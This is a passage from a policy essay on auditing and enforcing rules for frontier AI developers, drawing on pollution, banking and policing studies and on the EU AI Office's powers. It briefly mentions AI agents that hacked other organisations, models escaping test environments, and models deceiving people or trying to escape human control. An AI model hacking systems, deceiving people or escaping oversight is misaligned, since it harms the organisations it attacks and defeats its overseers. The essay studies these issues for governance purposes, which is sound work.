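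A law would still have to specify how much inspectors may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines risks across the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

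They recommend the first level, which they describe as the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In their view, the third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally possible. If that is right, even an inspector with full legal powers would for now have to trust the company to some extent. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, all of which stand to get more work if governments adopt its advice, though admitting that the best audits are not yet possible does little to promote their services.

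Brundage and colleagues would combine three kinds of checks: periodic examinations of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture; extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident; and automated monitoring of things that change daily. An audit's conclusion would expire automatically once the assumptions behind it stopped being true.

### Examiners who side with the bank

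The main objection to continuous inspection is the risk of capture, where the regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. An inspector who spends every day inside a company depends on its staff for information, eats lunch with them and may hope to work there. Campaigns carry less of this risk because inspectors who come from elsewhere for a few weeks have little time to make friends.

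After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, why its supervisors, many of whom worked inside the banks, had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisors who deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

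The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, had resident examiners at Wells Fargo while employees there were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found that examiners had learned of 700 whistleblower complaints by January 2010, but found no evidence that they had investigated the cause. Federal regulators first fined the bank over the accounts in 2016.

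Neither report proves that being stationed inside a bank made the examiners lenient, because neither compares them with examiners who visited from outside. The staff at the Comptroller's office may have been overworked or too trusting without being captured. Still, the Wells Fargo case shows that an inspector can have every chance to discover a problem and not act on it. In the savings and loan study, however, lenders behaved worse when their supervisors left, so imperfect supervisors may still be much better than none.

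Critics have already raised the objection against METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no. The post is polemical, but some of its evidence comes from METR itself. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with people from AI labs. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a great deal of money. Gyges argues that METR was never independent, rather than that it was captured.

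METR has described this kind of dependence in its spring pilot, which relied on good relationships with the companies. That reliance affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR set itself a fairly high bar before objecting to a redaction, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a customer or a legislator might want them. METR stands by its conclusions, and since it disclosed these compromises, it is probably not hiding much larger ones.

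Its record also includes public disagreement. METR (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-driven research, and that it expected Anthropic to revise the report. The October and November reviews were critical too. All of this came before METR had spent much time in Anthropic's offices, so we can't infer from it what effect a year of sharing those offices will have.

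Goodfire's position is more awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Whatever Goodfire's reasons for refusing, most auditors could not keep a client that had made them such an offer.

### Auditors who told the truth

The best answer to the capture objection also comes from Gujarat. Under the state's rules, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a reform of this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 473 plants to either the reform or the old rules.

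In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so an auditor couldn't win business by being lenient. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee. Technical staff later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. The reform made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from incentives, not skill. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

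This is much better evidence than the stories about bank examiners, because the experiment changed the auditors' incentives and nothing else. But it tested the reforms as a package, so we don't know whether random assignment would have worked without central payment or repeated measurements.

The AI arrangements have little of this package. Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who come in, and it can use that approval to screen for security problems and conflicts of interest. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor, which is the part of the old Gujarat system that did the most to encourage false reports.

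Some payment arrangements reduce developers' financial influence over evaluators. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs. Under Anthropic's policy, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods for people who move between the company and an assessor. But an evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still lack secure funding elsewhere. An evaluator that relies on donations also still needs access to stay relevant, and only the developer can provide that.

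A government could fix this fairly cheaply while there are only a handful of frontier developers by charging each a fee, paying evaluators from the fund and assigning them by lot or in rotation. The shortage of qualified evaluators is a practical problem for assigning them by lot. Brundage and colleagues call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on government support for embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

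Back-checks would be the hardest feature to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe into the same chimney and compare its reading with the first team's. Two teams examining the same AI model may use different methods, and neither has a settled way to measure whether the model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is therefore premature, and that companies should publish their evidence so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of the evidence those researchers would need.

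OpenAI could start a limited version now. It already has four assessors in its offices or on their way there, and it could let one of them repeat a random sample of another's tests on the same model with the same tools. This would catch an assessor who had misreported a result, but not two who had both run the wrong test.

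## The case for responsive regulation

Under responsive regulation, a regulator that finds a violation starts with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions only if the firm does not cooperate. This approach lies between the extremes seen in Gujarat and Linyi. Gujarat's pollution regulator rarely penalised ordinary violators, so doubling its inspections achieved little. The authorities in Linyi shut down polluters and law-abiding factories alike.

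### The pyramid

The idea comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator should do most of its work at the wide base, by advising and persuading firms. The levels above are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up when a firm refuses to put things right and back down when the firm cooperates.

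Persuasion is cheaper than a court case, so a regulator with few staff can deal with more firms. It also suits firms that broke a rule because they didn't understand it, which is likely to be common while safety practices for advanced AI are still immature. Punishing a company that was trying to comply can make it secretive. Ayres and Braithwaite saw companies as having contradictory commitments, to profit but also to the law and to their own reputation. An AI developer may employ both an engineer who wants to report an incident and an executive who wants to bury it, and a heavy fine for an honest report strengthens the executive's case against reporting the next incident.

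A firm that cares only about money can agree politely with everything the regulator asks and then do nothing. It will comply only if it expects something worse to follow, so persuasion depends on a credible threat of severe sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite called a regulator that has powerful sanctions but seldom uses them a "benign big gun". They also wanted plenty of intermediate sanctions, because a company knows that a regulator whose only weapon is to close it down will hardly ever do so.

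### A game with many rounds

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the political scientist John Scholz had already explained why a firm and a regulator might both prefer cooperation and still fail to achieve it. He treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma. The firm either complies or evades. The regulator is either flexible, overlooking trivial breaches and allowing time to fix serious ones, or strict, enforcing every rule to the letter. The payoffs below are invented, with the firm's listed first.

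| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm evades | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm's payoff is 1 higher if it evades and the regulator's is 1 higher if it is strict, whatever the other does. Each therefore ends up with 1, although both would have received 3 if the firm had complied and the regulator had not been strict.

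Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose the regulator stays flexible until the firm evades, and is strict from then on. By evading, the firm gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Let *δ* be the weight the firm gives to the next round compared with this one, so that *δ* = 0.9 means it values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff today. The firm's later losses add up to 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), and it cooperates when

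2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1

which holds when *δ* is at least one third. Scholz's regulator is more forgiving. It plays tit for tat, copying whatever the firm did in the previous round, so a firm that starts complying again soon gets flexible treatment back. With these payoffs the threshold is still one third.

The threshold depends on how much an evading firm loses under strict enforcement. If it still earned 2.5 under a strict regulator, it would lose only 0.5 a round, and *δ* would have to be at least two thirds. If it earned 3, no firm would cooperate, however patient it was.

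The game also assumes that the regulator notices evasion. If the regulator noticed only one evasion in ten, and stayed strict permanently once it did, a firm would need a *δ* of at least 0.83 to cooperate. Responsive regulation therefore can't replace inspection.

Frontier developers fit the game well in that there are only a few of them and each will deal with the same regulators for years, but their patience is less certain. A company that expects the race to build much more powerful AI to be decided within two years may care little about its relations with a regulator in year three, and a low *δ* makes evasion attractive even if later penalties are large.

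### Two lists of firms

Regulators can also respond to a firm's behaviour by changing how often inspectors visit. The economist Winston Harrington (1988) wanted to explain why most American polluters seemed to comply even though regulators inspected them rarely and hardly ever fined them. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, he showed that a regulator can get much more compliance from the same inspections and small fines if it treats firms differently according to their records.

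Take the 100 firms from the crackdown example, with a compliance cost of 3 a month, a fine of 10 and 15 inspections a month. Now suppose the regulator keeps two lists:

| | Clean list | Watch list |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of inspection | 5% | 20% |
| If the inspector finds a violation | No fine, but the firm moves to the watch list | Fine of 10 |
| If the inspector finds compliance | Nothing changes | One chance in eight of returning to the clean list |

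A firm on the watch list that never complies pays an average of 2 a month in fines (0.2 × 10). If it complies instead, at a cost of 3 a month, it takes an average of 40 months to return to the clean list and spends 120. It can then violate the rule for an average of 20 months before an inspector catches it and the cycle starts again. Over those 60 months it pays 120, which is also 2 a month. The chance of getting off the watch list therefore gives the firm just enough reason to comply while it is on the list, even though a month of compliance costs more than the expected fine.

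On average, 67 firms are on the watch list and comply, and 33 are on the clean list and don't. That takes about 15 inspections a month. The same number produced no compliance when the regulator spread them evenly, and 50 compliant firms when it aimed them at a named group. The calculation assumes that firms care as much about a cost three years away as about one today. Getting the same compliance from less patient firms would take a higher fine or more inspections.

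In this example every firm breaks the rule whenever its record is clean. That may be tolerable for smoke, since a factory that emits too much for 20 months does limited damage and then cleans up. A regulator that worries about a catastrophe can't let each developer's first offence go unpunished. With only five developers to watch, it may not need to limit inspections either.

### Escalating penalties for air pollution

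American air-pollution enforcement works somewhat like Harrington's model. The Environmental Protection Agency designates the plants with the most serious or repeated violations as high priority violators, which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines until they resolve their violations. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effect of this escalation by fitting a model to the behaviour of real plants. In the model, plants decide when to invest in pollution control, knowing that a violation today will affect how the regulator treats them later.

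They then used the model to simulate a regulator that ignores a plant's history but keeps total fines the same. Damage from pollution rose by 164 percent. Escalation works well in the model because the threat of the higher level makes plants invest while the fines they pay are still small.

This is the best estimate of the value of escalation, but no regulator has tested it in an experiment. It depends on the model's assumptions about how far ahead plants look and how well they understand the system. The earlier finding that facilities broke the rules less often once the agency put them on its watch list, even while the list was secret, also suggests that escalation works. Both results concern violations that instruments can measure and plants can fix by buying equipment, which makes it fairly easy to decide which plants should face stricter or lighter enforcement.

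### The AI Office's ladder

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers that look a lot like the pyramid. Articles 91, 92 and 93 cover information, evaluations and corrective measures, and Article 101 covers fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the first three as designed to escalate in sequence. Removal from the market also falls under Article 93, but it comes last in the table because it is harsher than most fines.

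| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | No formal power needed | Ask questions, clarify the rules and suggest improvements |
| Information | Article 91 | Demand documents and information |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it |
| Measures | Article 93 | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk |
| Fine | Article 101 | Fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
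| Removal from the market | Article 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The AI Office intends to spend most of its time on the lowest step, dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The Office had already held such dialogues for a year before it could fine anyone, and it expected to continue or intensify them. It also has a practical reason to start with dialogue, since it was adding only 38 people to monitor AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

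The European Commission can escalate from dialogue to considerable powers. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and fines work. Evaluators may demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the computers that run it. That access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine, whereas METR needed an invitation to get similar access at Anthropic.

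When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. Apollo and METR, which have agreements with leading developers, would have to declare those agreements. The rule doesn't automatically exclude either organization, but it could make some of the most experienced evaluators harder to appoint.

A company can also avoid further action by offering commitments that deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. It can reopen proceedings to fine the company if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly. This would be a legal form of tit for tat, since the regulator relents when the company cooperates but can act again if it stops cooperating.

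The Commission can skip steps when it escalates enforcement. Before it opens fine proceedings, it can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. An ordinary fine takes longer because the company must have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing.

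### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 1 September, but Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had already confirmed the requests to a reporter on 26 August.

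*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports, citing a spokesman, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests. That number mostly reflects requests about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on the interview with Virkkunen, reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety.

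The Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Private groups that publish scorecards have struggled to find out several of these things, and a company can ignore their questions without risking a fine.

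The AI Office followed the theory closely in choosing recipients, moving companies up a step when the step below had failed. Virkkunen said that not every provider received the request for information because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores this request too, the Commission can issue another, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine.

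The copyright requests also show that a year of friendly reminders with no threat behind them was not enough. Developers had been required to publish the training-data summary for a year before the Commission could fine anyone, and by then it had more than 30 companies to pursue. Some of them may have had an excuse, since older models have until August 2027 to comply. If many of these companies publish their summaries over the next few months, the most likely reason will be that the Commission can now fine them.

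Skipping the companies already in dialogue is riskier, because a developer with a large policy team can answer every email promptly and still have poor security. Christoph suggested sending requests to all the companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, to establish a routine baseline and find gaps early. Asking all five or so frontier developers the same safety questions would take little work and let the AI Office compare their answers.

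### More trust for companies that sign

According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise more trust to companies that sign the Code of Practice. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by May 2026. Meta, the most prominent company that hadn't, had to choose between accepting the Code and facing closer scrutiny.

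This resembles Harrington's two lists, except that a company gets lighter treatment under the Code by making a promise, while a firm in his model leaves the watch list only after an inspector has found it complying. The Code therefore gives companies a good reason to sign but a weaker reason to keep their promise, and in Harrington's model the firms on the lightly inspected list are the ones that cheat.

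Signing is also a poor guide to which companies will cause trouble. Mistral signed, and the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for safety in July. OpenAI and Anthropic signed too, and the Commission is now assessing their replies to questions about AI agents that hacked other organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office could fix the incentive by making extra trust temporary and renewing it only after an evaluation finds that the company keeps its commitments.

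### Firms whose motives are hard to read

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, law professors at the London School of Economics, set out several objections in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). A regulator that escalates in response to a firm's behaviour must work out the reasons for that behaviour. A firm may break a rule because it is greedy or badly organised, or because its competitors are breaking the rule too, and threats will work better in some of these cases than in others. Baldwin and Black wanted regulators to consider a firm's culture, the wider pressures on it, how different enforcement tools interact and whether the regulator's own methods are working.

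Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the pyramid is useful because the regulator doesn't know a firm's motives at the start. The regulator tries persuasion first, and the firm's reaction helps show whether it is willing to comply. Similarly, a doctor who isn't sure of a diagnosis may try the mildest treatment first and see whether the patient improves.

Responsive regulation works only if the regulator can tell whether a developer has improved. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a training-data summary, but if the regulator asks it to make its models less likely to deceive people, the two may honestly disagree about whether it succeeded. An unwilling developer can then hold meetings and produce documents for years while staying at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, where the regulator relies on persuasion rather than penalties.

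Baldwin and Black also pointed out that gradual escalation makes little sense for catastrophic risks, where a regulator may have to go straight to its strongest sanction. Braithwaite accepts this in his later work, where he treats starting at the base as a presumption that a regulator can abandon for strong reasons. The EU's interim measures also allow this, although the Commission would have to recognise the danger in time.

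### A strategy that regulators seldom follow

In *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) looked for responsive regulation in practice, using survey data on how Australian businesses had experienced investigations by the country's competition and consumer regulator. They found little evidence that the regulator played tit for tat. In the few cases where it seemed to, firms' behaviour improved as the theory predicts.

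Responsive regulation was rare in the Australian study, even though the regulator knew the theory well and much of it was developed in Australia. This suggests that the strategy is hard to carry out, though defenders can say that it hasn't failed if nobody has followed it. It is probably hard because most firms meet a competition regulator only once or twice, and the strategy needs repeated dealings. The AI Office is better placed, because it deals with the same few frontier developers every month. The Australian result is probably a better guide for the thousands of businesses that build AI applications.

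Parker had identified a political problem in an earlier article, *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), which examined how the same Australian regulator enforced the law against cartels. A fine big enough to deter a large company may be more than the company can pay or a court will impose. Responsive regulation can avoid this problem by persuading managers that the offence is wrong and not merely expensive. But if politicians and the public don't also think it is wrong, the regulator faces a trap. Firms treat fines as a business cost if the regulator drops the moral message, and if it keeps the message, they feel unfairly stigmatised and lobby to weaken the regulator.

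Breaches of AI rules vary in how serious they look to outsiders. Most people would see a late training-data summary as missing paperwork, but they would think it serious if a developer hid that its model had broken into another company's computers. The industry has also shown, through its political fund in the United States, that it will fight regulation. A regulator can reduce the risk of a backlash by choosing its early cases carefully and saving its harshest language for conduct that outsiders would also find shocking. It can't eliminate that risk, because some of the most important safety work consists of dull precautions against things that have never happened.

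Close and friendly dialogue also brings back the problem of capture. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, in which public interest groups get the same information as the regulator and can act if it does not. The EU has adopted a little of this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that an official Advisory Forum, which hears from the AI Office about enforcement, elected a co-chair from a civil liberties group in November.

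None of these groups sits in on the compliance dialogues. The procedural rules give a company that builds on someone else's model the right to comment before the Commission closes a case that began with the company's complaint, but they give no such right to a campaign group or a worried employee.

### Could the EU withdraw a leading model?

The pyramid works only if companies believe the Commission would use the sanction at the top. Withdrawing a leading AI model would hurt European businesses, hospitals and government offices that had done nothing wrong and had built the model into their work. The United States might also retaliate, as President Trump has threatened to do over European rules for digital companies. A developer could therefore reasonably doubt that the Commission would take that step.

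Invented figures suggest how much this doubt matters. The developer in the earlier example, with a turnover of €10 billion, risks a fine of up to €300 million. If a quarter of its turnover comes from the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it €2.5 billion in sales. If it sees a 5% chance that the Commission would exclude it, its expected loss of sales is €125 million, less than half the maximum fine. The chance would have to reach 12% for that expected loss to equal the maximum fine, assuming the fine was sure to be imposed.

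A European authority has forced a leading AI product off a national market before. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and new age checks. The order was temporary and the conditions for lifting it were clear, which probably encouraged OpenAI to comply. But ChatGPT was only four months old, few organisations depended on it, and the changes were fairly cheap. A developer might resist much harder if the Commission demanded that it retrain its best model.

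The Commission's threat to keep a model off the market is more believable when customers can switch to a similar one than when every leading developer has broken the same rule. Blocking a model before launch is also easier than recalling one that millions of people already depend on. Politics will matter too, since a Commission that wants Europe to have its own leading AI developer may hesitate longest to act against Mistral.

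A recall can stop official distribution of a model whose weights are free to download, such as many from DeepSeek and Mistral, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. Removing a dangerous model from the European market also wouldn't stop its developer from using it internally in California. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

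The Commission may not need to use its strongest sanction if companies see it use the middle ones. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its main duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously. He offers no measurements, so his judgement is weaker evidence than the pollution studies.

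The AI Office could sensibly start by fining developers that ignore information requests. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing such a request is punishable on its own, so the Commission wouldn't first have to prove that a model is dangerous. Customers would keep their access to the model. And a developer that had seen a rival fined would have more reason to believe that the Commission might delay its next model.

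## Does compliance last after the crackdown ends?

A campaign saves a regulator money only if firms keep complying after the inspections end. If firms stop complying at once, the regulator must either pay for continuous inspection or accept violations most of the time. Defenders of campaigns and of continuous inspection therefore disagree first about residual deterrence, meaning compliance that continues after a crackdown ends.

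### Foot patrols in Philadelphia

In a 1990 review of police crackdowns, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman distinguished initial deterrence, the drop in offending during a crackdown, from residual deterrence, the drop that persists after it ends. He argued that both can decay. Offenders tend to overestimate their chance of getting caught when a crackdown begins, and as they learn the real chance, offending can rise again even before the police leave. Some of the benefit can last after the police leave because offenders may take a while to notice. Sherman advised police to keep crackdowns short and rotate them at random among many places, so that each place gets the strong early effect and then some residual deterrence without further policing.

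*Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (Sorg, Haberman and colleagues, 2013) used data from a randomised experiment to test whether the effect of a crackdown fades while it is running and whether any of it lasts afterwards. In 2009, Philadelphia sent 240 new police officers to patrol 60 violent parts of the city on foot, and violent crime there fell by 23 percent compared with similar places that had no patrols. The effect weakened during the patrols that lasted 22 weeks but not during those that lasted 12, which supports Sherman's advice to keep crackdowns short. But Sorg and colleagues found no residual deterrence at any of the sites, even though some commanders kept a few officers on foot after the experiment officially ended, which should have made a lasting effect easier to find.

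Other police crackdowns have had mixed results. In one experiment, the effect of raids on crack houses disappeared within two weeks, but drug markets in Jersey City had fewer calls about disorder for seven months after a crackdown. The benefits usually fade rather quickly, according to a police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

Drug dealers are a poor model for companies, because a company can buy equipment or write procedures that stay in place after the inspector leaves. The best evidence on companies comes from Chinese power plants.

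### Coal plants that switched off their scrubbers

Between December 2015 and late 2017, China's central government sent environmental inspectors to every province in five rounds. Each team stayed for about a month, made unannounced visits to firms and opened hotlines for complaints. The teams punished more than 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials accountable.

In *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, Karplus and Wu (2020) tracked sulphur dioxide around 973 coal power plants in 89 cities from May 2014 to May 2018. They used weekly averages of hourly readings from the air monitor nearest to each plant. A nearby monitor can also pick up pollution from elsewhere, but in Henan province the readings matched well with measurements from inside the smokestacks.

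Karplus and Wu compared plants in cities under inspection with plants in other cities during the same weeks. Comparing pollution before and after the inspections would prove little on its own, because pollution also changes with the weather and the demand for electricity. In a made-up example, if sulphur dioxide fell by 30 percent around the inspected plants and by 5 percent around the others, they would attribute a fall of about 25 percentage points to the inspections.

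The method works only if the government's choice of cities did not depend on expected changes in their pollution, which seems a fair assumption here. Inspectors eventually visited every province, officials chose the order for reasons such as regional balance, and localities had at most six weeks' notice. The researchers also gave more weight to comparison plants that resembled the inspected ones in age, ownership, location and earlier pollution.

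Sulphur dioxide around the plants was roughly a quarter lower while the inspectors were in town. In the city averages, the difference between inspected and other cities disappeared about eight weeks after the inspectors left. In the estimates for individual plants, it shrank more gradually and reached zero between 24 and 36 weeks. The final published version of the study puts the fall at 25 to 52 percent and finds that 54 to 62 percent of the improvement, rather than all of it, disappeared once the scrutiny ended. Most of the improvement therefore appears to have been temporary, though perhaps not all of it.

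Pollution came back after the inspections because the plants had cut it mainly by running scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust. About 80 percent of the plants already owned one, but running it takes labour and energy, and by one estimate costs as much as a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Plants could also have cut pollution by generating less electricity, so Karplus and Wu looked at nitrogen oxides, which rise with output, around plants that had no equipment for removing them. Nitrogen oxides fell by only 3 to 7 percent during inspections, so most of the drop in sulphur dioxide must have come from scrubbers. For nearly six months afterwards, output was 3 to 6 percent above its earlier level, possibly because the plants were making up for lost production.

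So most of these plants had the equipment and knew how to use it. In an earlier version of the paper, Karplus and Wu (2019) reason that if ignorance had been the problem, the inspectors would have corrected it and pollution would have stayed low. The plants lacked a reason to keep paying to use the equipment once the inspectors had gone. The central environment ministry could have seen the pollution return, because automatic monitors sent it their readings.

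The US government shutdown that began in late 2018 interrupted routine inspections by sending nearly 600 Environmental Protection Agency pollution inspectors home for more than a month. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025) reported in The Invading Sea that particle pollution from the more than 200 coal plants they studied rose by about 15 to 20 percent as soon as the shutdown began and dropped again as soon as inspections resumed. Years of routine inspection had apparently left these plants with no more lasting habits than a month-long campaign left the Chinese ones, so the advantage of routine inspection is that it normally continues.

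### Who is in charge afterwards

During the inspections, Chinese state-owned plants that answered to the provincial or national government cleaned up as much as the rest. After the inspectors left, these plants went back to polluting sooner than state-owned plants that answered to the city or a lower level of government. Plant size alone could not explain the difference.

Karplus and Wu think managers were guessing how strict their remaining overseers would be. After the central team left, a city's environmental bureau had to oversee the plants alone. A plant that outranks the city has little to fear from that bureau, but the manager of a city-owned plant could not be sure of getting off lightly. The researchers suggest that the central government should monitor the high-ranking companies directly and continuously. When the second round of inspections began in 2019, it included direct inspections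 of two of these companies.

Authority may also explain why a different kind of campaign can have lasting effects. Between 2014 and 2016, China's environment ministry summoned local leaders, including the mayor of Linyi, for "administrative talks" about pollution in their areas. *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement* (Dong, Ran and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect could last beyond the short term. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the central government having both formal authority (the right to make a decision) and real authority (actual control over it). They also found that the campaign worked better where local officials were older, better educated or longer in their posts.

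Central authority made compliance last in one study, while centrally owned plants relapsed first in the other. Both can be true because central ownership doesn't ensure that anyone keeps watching a plant. A mayor who has had to answer to the ministry stays in the city after the talk and can put pressure on its factories every week. Nobody with power over the high-ranking power plants seems to have kept up the pressure after the inspection team left.

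A local CAC office might have as much trouble with an AI developer that Beijing favours, and a campaign from Beijing would change that company's behaviour only while Beijing paid attention.

### Inspectors who keep coming back

When the first inspections began, nobody outside the government could know whether there would be more. In December 2017, after the first round had ended, the government announced that it would repeat them. A second round ran from 2019 to 2022. By May 2025 a third was under way, and new regulations had given the inspections a higher legal status, according to *new round of central environmental inspections under upgraded rules*.

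The strongest claim for lasting effects is about repeated campaigns. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* uses confidential government data from 2014 to 2018 on firms in six polluting industries, including readings from automatic smokestack monitors. The gap in violations between economically influential firms and other firms narrowed from 2016, and by 2018, between the first two rounds of inspections, it was no longer statistically significant. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the threat that the inspectors would return.

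Repeated inspections may also influence local officials. Zhu and Wang (2025) point out in *Credible signaling to promote local compliance* that a local government may not know how serious Beijing is about a policy. One wave of inspections could reflect a passing enthusiasm, but each further wave makes that harder to believe.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a smaller gap between firms does not necessarily mean less pollution. In an invented example, an influential firm commits 20 violations a year and a minor one commits 10. If both commit 15 after the inspections, the gap has closed but the total is still 30. The study also has no comparison group of uninspected firms, and China was tightening its emission standards during the same years. Karplus and Wu note that inspection teams returned in 2018 to check on earlier violations, so that year was not entirely free of inspectors.

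For these reasons, both main findings can be true. Power plants could have returned to their old level of pollution while the most influential firms in a city lost their special freedom to pollute. The timing also differs, since most of the power plants' relapses came before anyone knew that the inspections would recur, and the gap between firms closed fully only after this was announced.

Studies of citywide air quality have produced conflicting results. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the first round had a lasting effect, mainly on sulphur dioxide and coarse particles. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* (2019) reports no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. City air contains pollution from many sources, so the readings taken next to power plants are a better guide to what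 companies did.

Large violations can continue for years between rounds of a campaign, even when everyone expects it to return. In June 2025, China Daily reported that inspectors had found a company in the city of Dezhou with two unapproved steel furnaces. The company had illegally produced 670,000 tons of steel since 2022, the year the second round ended. The inspectors criticised "inadequate daily supervision" in the area, a gap that visits every few years can't fill.

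### Costs that come once and costs that come every month

Laoganma, which makes a popular sauce, is one company that did change for good. It pays a lot of tax in the city of Guiyang, and the local government had signed a contract that limited environmental enforcement against it. Greasy fumes from its plants had bothered the neighbours for years, and when central inspectors arrived in April 2017, they received 19 complaints about the fumes in three days. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* reports that Laoganma fixed the problem after months of pressure from several levels of government, by using new technology and moving its factory.

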